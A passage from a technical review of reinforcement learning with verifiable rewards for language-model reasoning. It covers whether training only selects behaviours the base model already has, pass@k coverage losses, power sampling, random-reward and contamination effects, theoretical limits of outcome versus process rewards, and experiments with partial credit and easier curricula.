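| boxnet (write a plan for moving boxes) | 2% → 10% | 35% → 49% (16,384 attempts) |
| graph_color_vertex20 (colour a 20-node graph) | 0% → 88% | 90% → 100% (4,096 attempts) |

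The graph-colouring gap was closing fast. The starting model had reached 41% with 1,024 attempts, and doubling the attempts once or twice more might have closed the gap. Boxnet is the hardest case for the selection account to explain. Its gap grew from 7 points at one attempt to 15 at 16,384, whereas it would have shrunk if training had only helped the model find the same solutions sooner. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have made partly reliable subskills work together, or made answers fit the required format more often. They had already repaired common formatting errors before scoring, so format is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one.

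They also compared reinforcement learning with SFT from the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same dataset. At 256 samples, SFT held or raised coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, DAPO reached 55.2%, the base model 63.2% and SFT 66.9%. So further training can raise coverage above the base model's. But SFT learns from solutions that the model did not write, so this result is compatible with the narrower claim that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts mostly selects among behaviours the base model already has.

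### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem at these larger budgets. With 8,192 attempts, uniform guessing would almost always hit the right AIME answer. Real models guess less evenly (the 1.5B starting model still missed 20% of AIME 2025), but a score near 100% at such a budget is weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They found at least one correct argument for 24 of the 25 hardest questions that the base model had answered correctly. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that looked easy to guess, they found one for 5 of 6 problems; a seventh was too ambiguous to count. The trained model's results were similar, at 23 of 25 and 4 of 6.

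Human readers can be lenient, however. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924, when the sum is 2,024. It also adds 437 and 468 to get 805, when the sum is 905. The formula is right and the two errors of 100 cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct. Whether the model could solve that problem depends on how strictly one grades the working.

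*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than pass@k that counts an attempt only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. It uses the same estimator as pass@k, but replaces the number of correct answers with the number of attempts that meet both conditions. If 8 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer and only one of them does so by sound reasoning, the estimate of pass@128 is about 66%, while that of CoT-Pass@128 is 12.5%.

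The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using up to 1,024 attempts. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged every chain of thought three times, and the researchers reported separate results for requiring one, two or all three judgments to be favourable. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was largest on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

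That weakens the claim that base models overtake trained ones in reasoning, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and a fallible judge. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model needed only a few tries to find sound solutions, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. A lower CoT-Pass@K also does not show that the base model lacked the reasoning altogether.

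The same paper explains how a reward for answers alone can favour sound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. If sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, overall accuracy is 26%, and the average GRPO advantage is about +1.46 for sound attempts and −0.36 for flawed ones. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, even though the checker grades only the final answer. This is also a form of selection, since the model had to produce those sound attempts before training began.

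Guessing matters much less in programming, but the evidence conflicts. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its 7B model stayed about 10% ahead of its distilled starting model at every sample budget from 1 to 1,024 on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems. Wu and colleagues tested what seems to be the same pair on the same benchmark with 2,048 samples, and found the starting model level or slightly ahead, at 64.1% to 63.4%. The gap had held steady over ten doublings of the budget, so one more is unlikely to have closed it. Differences in prompts, problem subsets or answer processing seem more likely to explain the conflict, which would then come partly from the evaluation code.

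### Sharpening without any training

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on responses the base model already favours, better sampling should achieve the same thing without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by drawing responses from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(y | x)^α with α above 1. This widens the gap between likely and unlikely responses. At α = 4, a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

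Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. For example, if opening A leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each, then low-temperature sampling with α = 2 weights the openings by 0.4² and 0.6², which gives A a 31% probability. The power distribution weights them by 0.4² and 3 × 0.2², which gives A a 57% probability. It favours openings that lead to one likely solution over openings that lead to many less likely ones.

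Nobody can compute the power distribution directly, because it requires a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain:

1. The model extends its response by a block of tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the response so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts or rejects the new version depending on how probable the base model makes each one. With α = 4 and ordinary sampling for the rewrites, a version half as probable as the old one replaces it one time in eight, and a more probable version always does.
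4. After several rewrites, the program moves on to the next block.

Karan and Du's method uses no correct answers at any step, yet they report that it nearly matches GRPO on MATH-500 and beats it on some tasks outside GRPO's training domain, such as the programming test HumanEval, without losing diversity over repeated samples. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster than their method, and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

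Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that the result did not carry over to harder problems. They trained three base models with GRPO and gave power sampling the same limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points to ordinary sampling, but the trained models still scored roughly 10 points higher. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain. With power sampling, Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 20.0% to 16.7% on the 2024 exam, while its trained counterpart scored 26.7%. Power sampling also ended in repetition about twice as often. Perhaps an improved sampler would handle long solutions better, but for now sharpening explains gains on moderately difficult problems better than gains on hard ones.

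### Steering the base model with a few tokens

Power sampling uses only the base model. Zhang and colleagues also tried correcting the base model's choice of some tokens. At every step, their program compares the most likely next token under Qwen3-4B-Base with the most likely one under the GRPO-trained version. If the two differ, it uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model alone scored 19.3%, so the method recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

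The trained model nearly always opened with the word "Alright", and forcing the base model to start that way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, an increase equal to about 35% of the gain from training. This strongly supports the selection account. One common word teaches no mathematics, so it must have moved the base model into a more useful way of responding that was already available. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Venhoff and colleagues (2025), who concluded that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours that base models already have, such as backtracking.

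The other 56 percentage points or so of the recovered gain are harder to interpret. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per response, enough for the trained model to supply knowledge of its own. When the program used the base model's most likely token at the same points, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so the gain depended on the trained model's choices, not just on committing to the top token. The experiment shows that a small share of token choices produces the gain, but not that the base model could have made those choices unaided.

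### Rewards that carry no information

Further evidence comes from training with rewards unrelated to correctness. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Since random rewards contain no information about which solutions are right, the 21.4-point gain must have come from the model, the prompts or the training procedure.

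Random rewards have a systematic effect, which is puzzling because when the reward is independent of the response, the advantages average to zero for every response, and so does the basic policy-gradient update. One explanation is that GRPO's clipping of large changes strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, tends to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the entropy of the model's outputs, or how widely it spreads its probability.

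Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards, and from rewards for incorrect answers, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but found little or even negative effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also found that the official chat template badly lowered the Qwen base models' scores, so part of the apparent improvement may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the contamination explanation because its training datasets are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but this does not address whether test questions leaked.

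Random rewards helped Llama and OLMo2 models much less, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. The result shows that an improvement on an old benchmark can come almost entirely from what a particular model had already learned, but it does not show that models learn nothing from informative rewards. It should make readers suspicious of the many RLVR studies that rely on Qwen models and MATH-500.

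*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the effect as a measuring tool. The study trained models with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, sometimes preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Final accuracy differed sharply with and without the instruction in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Apparently, a prompt can elicit useful behaviour that some of the random updates then reinforce. Such training could serve as a baseline, because any improvement it produces does not come from feedback about correctness.

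### The pass@k price of pass@1

Ideal reweighting on each problem separately would never reduce coverage, so the losses of coverage need another explanation. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, derives them from problems sharing strategies. In Liu's model, strategy j solves problem x with a fixed probability q_xj, and the policy uses strategy j with the same weight w_j on every problem. Training multiplies each weight by exp(τ · f_j), where f_j is the strategy's average success rate over all problems and τ measures the amount of training, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Strategies that work well on average therefore gain weight, and the others lose it.

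Suppose that, out of 100 problems, one strategy solves each of 80 half the time and never solves the other 20, while a second strategy solves only those 20, also half the time. A policy that uses each strategy equally often has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@64 of almost 100%. If training makes the policy use the first strategy 99% of the time, without changing either strategy, pass@1 rises to about 40% and pass@64 falls to about 85%.

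Liu proves that if each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. The base model's pass@k is certain to overtake the trained model's at large k only if the hardest problems are among those that get worse, which happens when the strategies that solve them do worse than average overall. If training keeps the problems in the same order of difficulty, the two pass@k curves cross at most once. Requiring that no problem gets worse prevents the crossing, but under Liu's condition on strategies it also prevents any gain in pass@1.

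Concentrating on one strategy does no harm if that strategy is at least as good as the rest on every problem. Even when each strategy is the best on some problem, a near-generalist can take over without reducing performance on any problem. The harm also disappears if each problem has its own independent policy, so it depends on problems sharing strategies.

Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier". But this conclusion is built into the model, which holds the success rates q_xj fixed. The model puts the selection account in mathematical form and shows what would follow if that account were true. The theorem would not cover a run that made one strategy better at its own problems. It explains why a loss of coverage and a large gain in accuracy so often occur together, which per-problem reweighting could not explain.

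The measured loss of coverage also depends on whether the base and trained models are combined token by token or by whole responses. Zhang and colleagues compared their token-by-token combination with a mixture of whole responses from the two models, in proportions that gave the same pass@1. At 256 attempts per problem, the token-by-token combination solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, while the whole-response mixture solved 61.45%, about the same as the trained model alone (61.4%). The token-by-token combination needs more compute because each attempt runs both models, but it kept most of the gain in accuracy and lost less coverage than the whole-response mixture.

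## What theory says about learning beyond the base model

Experiments like these cannot show whether a longer run or a better algorithm would have got further. Theory can address that question, because in a simple enough model one can count the attempts any algorithm would need. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) does this for rewards on final answers. It finds that such rewards can greatly improve a model on problems it sometimes solves, but that on problems it practically never solves, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

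### A model simple enough to analyse

Their model generates an answer of exactly N tokens, choosing each from k options. A fixed function φ turns the prompt, the tokens so far and a candidate next token into a list of numbers, called features. The candidate's score is a weighted sum of its features, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This resembles training only the last layer of a language model. Each prompt has exactly one correct answer.

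The margin condition requires that, under some weight vector of length 1, the correct next token scores at least γ higher than every other token at every position, provided the tokens before it are correct. The model can therefore always represent a perfect solution, so any failure comes from the learning process. A smaller γ makes the task harder, and the features have length at most 1 so that γ has a fixed scale.

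Training uses the most basic form of policy gradient, in which the coefficient of ∇ log p(answer | prompt) is the reward, 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, so wrong answers produce no update. When the correct answer is sampled, it has the same effect as a labelled example in supervised training. The extra work in reinforcement learning, in this setup, is finding the labels by trial and error.

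The guarantee follows from counting how often the learner has to search. To reach an error rate of ε, it needs about 1/(γ²ε) prompts, as supervised learning would. On each prompt it first tries its current policy. If that fails, it samples from the base model, mixed with random guesses, until it finds the right answer. This takes about 1/α attempts if the base model gives the right answer with probability α. Under the margin condition, the first try fails only about 1/γ² times over the whole run, so the expensive search is fairly rare. The total number of reward queries is about

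(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.1, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is 110,000 queries. A learner that makes only one attempt per prompt needs about 1/(αγ²ε), or ten million. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that no algorithm can do much better than the first formula in the worst case.

### The likelihood quantile

In practice α differs from prompt to prompt, so the paper introduces the likelihood quantile, Q(ε). If the prompts are sorted from lowest to highest by the probability that the base model gives the right answer, Q(ε) is the probability a fraction ε of the way along the list.

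Suppose there are 100 equally common prompts. The base model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 on 90 of them, 0.001 on six and 10⁻¹² on four. Then Q(20%) is 0.2, Q(5%) is 0.001 and Q(3%) is 10⁻¹². To bring the overall error down to ε, the learner needs searches of about 1/Q(ε) attempts, which is about five for an error of 20%, a thousand for 5% and a trillion for 3%. Pass@1 accuracy could rise from 18% to about 96% before searches of a trillion attempts were needed, so the barrier is compatible with very large gains.

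Random guessing puts a ceiling of about kᴺ attempts on the search. That is still exponential in the length of the answer.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that better pretraining cannot, in general, remove the tail of hopeless prompts. For any pretraining algorithm, there is a task on which Q(ε) is no better than random guessing unless the model is trained on at least about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples. But with somewhat more examples than that, ordinary pretraining reaches an error of about ε by itself. In the worst case, then, the base model has either seen too few examples for outcome rewards to help or has little error left for them to remove.

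### Checking every token

With a process reward, the learner can check after every token whether the answer so far is correct. It can then sample one token at a time, keeping it if it passes the check and trying again if not. The base model only has to give each correct token a reasonable probability, given that the earlier ones are correct. The token-level likelihood quantile takes the lowest of these probabilities for each prompt and then the ε-quantile over prompts. Even for a model that guesses at random, this quantile is 1/k, however long the answer is. In the worst case, a process reward reduces the number of queries from about (kᴺ + 1/ε)/γ² to about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ².

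Forty tokens with two options each give 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², possible answers. A learner that guessed a thousand whole answers per second would need about 35 years on average to find the right one. A learner that checked each token would need two guesses per token on average, or 80 in all. It would need only 40 if it inferred the right option from each wrong guess.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the base model:

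| Probability of each correct token | Whole answers sampled until one is correct (average) | Single tokens sampled, with a check on each (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 trillion | 80 |
| 0.6 | 750 million | 67 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 40 |

If the base model gets each token right 90% of the time, outcome rewards are workable. Process rewards turn an impossible learning problem into a possible one only when the model is weak at many steps.

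Process rewards are so powerful here because they carry much more information. A failed whole answer rules out one possibility in a trillion, while each token check rules out half of those that remain. But such a reward is close to an answer key, since 40 yes-or-no replies reveal the entire solution. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume that the learner has accurate process rewards and leave open how to learn them. Real process rewards score the steps of an argument that could go many ways, and some of the scores are wrong, so only experiments with dense rewards can show how much of the advantage remains.

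### The simulation, and what the theorem leaves out

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also simulated the barrier, using answers of 128 tokens, each chosen from 32 options. Prompts were small variations on 32 central examples. After supervised pretraining, the base model gave the right answer with a probability below 10⁻¹² on four of the 32. They ran 4,000 steps of policy gradient with 1,024 samples per step. With outcome rewards, none of the four improved and the overall error levelled off, while with process rewards, the average probability of a correct answer on those four rose and the overall error kept falling.

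Training with outcome rewards failed largely because the model was so unlikely to answer the hard examples correctly. The run drew about 4.1 million answers, or 128,000 for each central example. At the base model's success rate, the chance of even one success on the four hard examples was less than one in a million. Only practice on the other 28 could have helped, but it could do little because the central examples were perpendicular, so most of what the model learned about one did not carry over to another.

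A second test in the paper used a real language model, sampling 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-8B and from its base model. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile at large ε, but both quantiles were zero at small ε. The paper takes this as a sign that post-training did not extend the model's support. This is weak evidence, because a model with a success rate of nearly 5% could still fail 64 times in a row, and both quantiles could be zero at small ε even if the models failed on different problems.

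The theorem's most important restriction is that it freezes the features, so practice on easy problems cannot help with hard ones by improving features that both rely on. Post-training may change features very little, though, in which case this restriction would matter less. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) makes a similar simplification and points to some evidence that post-training of deep networks behaves roughly this way. It is much less clear whether that holds for today's very long reinforcement-learning runs.

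The assumption of a single correct response is also unrealistic for mathematics or code, where a problem has an enormous number of acceptable solutions. Their total probability is the natural substitute for α, but the proof does not cover that case. Finally, the lower bounds are worst-case results, which show that some combination of task and base model defeats every algorithm but not how common such combinations are. Hard problems in a typical training set probably have far more in common with the easy ones than the simulation's perpendicular prompts did.

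### Where coverage comes from

If the resources reinforcement learning needs depend on coverage, then pretraining's effect on coverage matters. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) measure coverage with a coverage profile. The profile at N is the probability that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution, so a lower value means better coverage. They prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. This method draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

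Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pretraining, can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and does not occur in a training set of 500 examples. A model fitted to the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so the model's KL divergence from the truth is infinite. Yet its coverage is almost perfect, because it misses only one draw in 1,000. KL divergence also adds up over tokens, so it tends to grow with the length of the response. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage that does not depend on length in this way. When they trained models on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence improved steadily, but coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest loss is therefore not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning.

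All of this assumes that the pretraining data already contain good responses to the task with reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues explain how a model inherits coverage from its data, but not how it could succeed at a task the data do not cover.

Good responses can also be present in the data but rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to compute the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Some training sequences worked through the string one bit at a time, and the rest gave only the answer. With 50-bit strings and 25% of the sequences worked through, a model that always took the most likely next token was still no more accurate than chance after 50,000 pretraining steps, or 12.8 million sequences. Reinforcement learning then raised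 its accuracy to 100% almost immediately.

The model had learned the long method during pretraining. When sampled normally, it used that method about 25% of the time and got the right answer, and otherwise it gave a short guess that was right half the time. Always choosing the most likely token hid the long method. Long answers start with the same token as half the short ones. If p is the probability of a long answer, then after that token, continuing has weight p and stopping has weight (1 − p)/2, so the model continues only if p is above one third.

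Training on correct answers keeps all the long responses and only half the short ones, which doubles the odds of a long response in each round. Starting from p = 1%, six rounds are enough to pass the threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that the two stages together learn parity efficiently unless the long demonstrations are exponentially rare.

This is an advantage over next-token prediction alone, and it closely fits the selection account. The model has two modes, one of which always works, and reinforcement learning changes how likely it is to use each. In the multiplication experiments, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on five-digit numbers from near zero to high levels. With seven-digit numbers and worked examples in only 10% of the data, the model never learned the long method during pretraining. The working mode was therefore missing, and subsequent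 reinforcement learning failed too.

### Drawing samples and asking for rewards

Foster and colleagues distinguish the number of responses the learner must generate from the number whose reward it queries. The count of attempts combines the two. They define a coverage coefficient C as the largest factor by which the KL-regularised optimum makes any response more likely than the base model does. C is roughly the number of samples one must draw from the base model to get a very good response.

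The number of reward queries need not depend on C. In Foster and colleagues' model, the optimal policy depends on d features of the response, so a learner can find where high rewards lie with a number of queries that grows only polynomially in d. Generating the responses, however, takes a lot of computation. If the only excellent response is one the base model almost never writes, the learner can try different parameter settings until one makes that response likely, which takes exponentially many tries in d, or it can draw about C samples from the base model. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework requires at least one of these amounts of computation, though a strong KL penalty keeps C small.

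The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many responses but obtains rewards only for pairs that differ in a direction earlier pairs did not cover. This helps greatly when each reward requires an expert or a laboratory test, but much less in RLVR, where automatic checks use almost no compute and most of the compute goes to generating attempts.

They also find that token-level coverage can be enough without a process reward. If the optimal policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the base model does, C can still reach 2⁴⁰ for a response of 40 tokens. A variant of their algorithm in effect works out its own process reward, and the computation it needs depends on the factor of two rather than on C. It must be able to restart generation from any partial response, and it assumes that the features predict how well a partial response can turn out.

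### When outcomes are enough

The barrier concerns how hard it is to find good responses, so it is compatible with some theoretical results that seem to contradict it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from process rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, but they assume data that already cover good responses.

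How steps combine into an outcome also matters. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that outcome supervision makes learning harder by a factor of H, the number of steps, in the standard setting. It proves an exponential lower bound of order 2ᴴ for the case where success requires every step to be correct.

Many reasoning problems fall between these cases, because a model can recover from some of its mistakes. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies a model that chooses one of several fixed skills at each step. For each choice, the paper takes the probability of final success if the model makes that choice and divides it by the probability if it does not. Training on successful outcomes reinforces the choice if this ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the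 ratio is below 1. If the model recovers from each wrong step half the time, the right step doubles the chance of success however long the chain is, and the number of training iterations grows only with the square of the length. For the parity of an unknown subset of 40 bits, with no demonstrations, the right choice initially improves the odds by only about two parts in a trillion.

Barzilai and colleagues also show that good coverage does not guarantee success. In their example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model appends two digits, each 1 or 2. The response 1, 1 is always correct, while 2, 2 is correct only if the prompt is 1. Let p be the model's initial probability of choosing 1 at each step. A first digit of 1 then leads to success with probability p, and a first digit of 2 with probability (1 − p)/2. If p is below one third, training favours 2, and the model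 gets stuck at 50% success. This happens at p = 0.3, for example, even though the model initially gives the always-correct answer 9% of the time. It cannot happen if only one response is correct, which is one reason the assumption of a unique answer matters.

A learner can also learn more from outcome rewards if it can practise on shorter problems. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation of T steps in which an unknown rule updates a state. The learner can check the final state of any shorter stretch. The paper's algorithm splits the computation into blocks of B steps, learns to solve the blocks and chains the solutions together. Errors add up along the chain, so with L blocks the error on each must be below about 1/(4L) to keep the total below a quarter. The algorithm reaches this accuracy by combining several weak models, each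 trained on blocks that the earlier ones got wrong.

The base model then needs coverage only for blocks of length B, and training extends that coverage to length T. The proof requires a deterministic rule and a state that contains everything relevant about the past, which makes the task far more neatly structured than most mathematics. It also requires a checker that works on intermediate states. Still, each problem's reward depends only on its end state, so the barrier for full-length answers does not apply to outcome rewards in general.

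In these theorems, low coverage increases the number of samples needed, and the feedback determines by how much. In the earlier example of 40 binary choices and a base model that guesses at random, the search takes about a trillion attempts if only the complete answer is rewarded. If the task splits into checkable blocks of five choices, each block has only 32 possible answers. If every choice is checked, each takes two attempts on average. A problem that the base model fails to solve in a few thousand samples is therefore not necessarily beyond post-training, but it may well be out of reach of any practical run that rewards only complete answers to that problem.

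## Learning tasks the starting model never solves

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, rewarding only fully correct answers gives GRPO no training signal from that problem. Developers can get around this by giving partial credit for failed attempts, adding easier problems that need the same skills, or putting part of the solution in the prompt. Each method has taught a model to solve problems it had failed in every earlier sample, but each has also failed on other tasks.

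### A programming language invented for the test

The cleanest experiment on partial credit uses a language that no model could have seen in pretraining. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of programming tasks that test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it initially cannot. Some of the tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that accept or reject robots based on the string of coloured tape each robot carries.

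Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small text language. A "puller" node removes the first colour from the tape and sends the robot to a different node depending on the colour. A "painter" node adds a colour to the end. A robot that reaches the END node is accepted, and one that goes to NONE or loops forever is rejected. The researchers wrote new syntax and new puzzles, and solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites. The underlying idea is more familiar, because the programs are close to finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science. The prompt explains all the rules and gives one short example program.

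The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, with 742 problems for training and 100 for testing. In each puzzle, the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given run of colours, such as blue, red, red, red. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored zero at pass@128.

Plain GRPO, with a reward of 1 for passing every test case and 0 otherwise, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. This may be partly because a program can earn a good deal of credit without looking for the pattern. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

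The partial credit was still useful as a warm-up. From that checkpoint, Sun and colleagues switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then shot up to nearly 100%, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

The switch worked because, after the warm-up, the model succeeded occasionally instead of never. Each step used 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. At a success rate of one in 10,000, a correct program turns up about once every 13 steps. A single success has a large effect because it gets an advantage of about +3.9, while the 15 failures in its group get −0.26 each.

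Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking" and interpret it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. In supervised learning, where the term comes from, a network groks when it begins to generalise long after memorising its training examples, whereas in DELTA the jump was in success on the training problems themselves. Such a jump can happen without a discovery at that moment. If every success makes further successes proportionally more likely, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve that takes as long to climb from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to 50%. The first climb looks flat on an ordinary chart, so the important learning may have happened during the warm-up or the long plateau.

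The pattern also appeared with another model, Nemotron-14B, and with another Manufactoria family, REGEX, although success on REGEX collapsed when training continued for too long. Sun and colleagues found two ways to make the jump happen earlier, but reusing the model's earlier successful programs slowed the convergence that followed, and showing the model its failed test cases made training less stable.

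The warm-up did not work on PREPEND, a harder problem family in which programs must add colours to the front of the tape. Painters can only add to the end, so the program has to rotate the whole tape. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

### How far the training transferred

DELTA also includes BouncingSim, in which the model writes a program to predict the positions of objects bouncing around inside polygons. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems of six types, such as scenes with gravity, a rotating container or several objects. The starting model could already solve a few of these, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the beginning. After about 200 steps, success on the training problems jumped to around 70%. They then tested the model on new problems:

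| Test problems | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Same types and difficulty as in training | 70–85% |
| Same types, one level harder | 50–75% |
| Same types, two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Same types, three levels harder | Below 10% |
| Two trained types combined in one scene | 60–70% |
| Special scenes with perfectly periodic motion | Near zero |

Before training, the model scored close to zero on the combined scenes. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code, where a program can merge two modules, than in the mathematics problems of their earlier OMEGA benchmark. Training did not help on the periodic scenes, which they chose to require a different kind of solution. However, a fully correct simulator would also handle periodic motion, so the model's programs may instead have been only approximately right, but good enough for typical scenes.

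### When partial credit fails

Partial credit does not always help, even when the target is very simple, but it did in one experiment. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce one particular film quotation. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B produced it in 0.48% of 10,000 samples. An all-or-nothing reward raised this to 10.0%, while a reward based on edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the quotation) raised it to 48.8%.

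This is a large gain, but the starting model could already produce the behaviour about once in 200 samples. Qwen3-8B is a better test because it never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and it stayed at zero with both rewards. Qwen2-1.5B began at 0.31% and reached only 7.0% with the edit-distance reward. Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviours that the base model has almost no chance of producing, but their Qwen3-8B result is evidence against this.

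They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which asks for the number of integer solutions to 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 with both variables between −100 and 100. The equation factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y) = 0. The first factor gives 51 solutions and the second gives 67, but both include x = y = 0, so the answer is 117 rather than 118. The dense reward gave credit for five milestones, such as factoring the equation and removing the duplicate, and it gave 0.6 for answering 118. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 92.2% after training with the dense reward.

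Clay and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same problem, with a reward written around its solution, so their results are weak evidence about learning to solve problems in general. But they do show how training with partial credit can stall. Clay and colleagues also started from a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to avoid the correct solution. Dense rewards raised its average score to about 0.6, but its success rate stayed at zero. The answer 118 earns exactly 0.6, so the model may have settled on that near miss.

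Some rewards that researchers describe as dense contain no information when the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested two methods that score each step of a response by having a model continue from that point several times. If all the continuations fail, every step scores zero. When a stronger model wrote the continuations, at least about half of the steps received nonzero scores, but the model in training still learned nothing useful and often degenerated into repeating characters. Test cases avoid the all-zero scores because they can score a failed program directly.

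### Easier problems with the same procedure

Prakash and Buvanesh had more success by changing the training problems. In their task, the model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and must find the path from the centre to a particular endpoint. The target version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved it during training. A model that could reliably follow one branch would succeed one time in ten by picking a branch at random, so the starting model probably could not reliably follow even one.

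They then replaced half of the training problems with smaller graphs that had five branches of five nodes. The model learned these first and then solved about 85% of the large graphs, with the same algorithm and rewards only for complete answers. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones. Because the model uses the same parameters for both sizes, practice on the small graphs had raised its success rate on the large ones enough for it to earn rewards on them and learn from them directly.

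Some easier problems did not help. When the easier graphs had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection but not to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training set but solved none of the hard half. Training on a mixture of all four kinds of graph worked, so the developers did not need to know in advance which easy problems would help.

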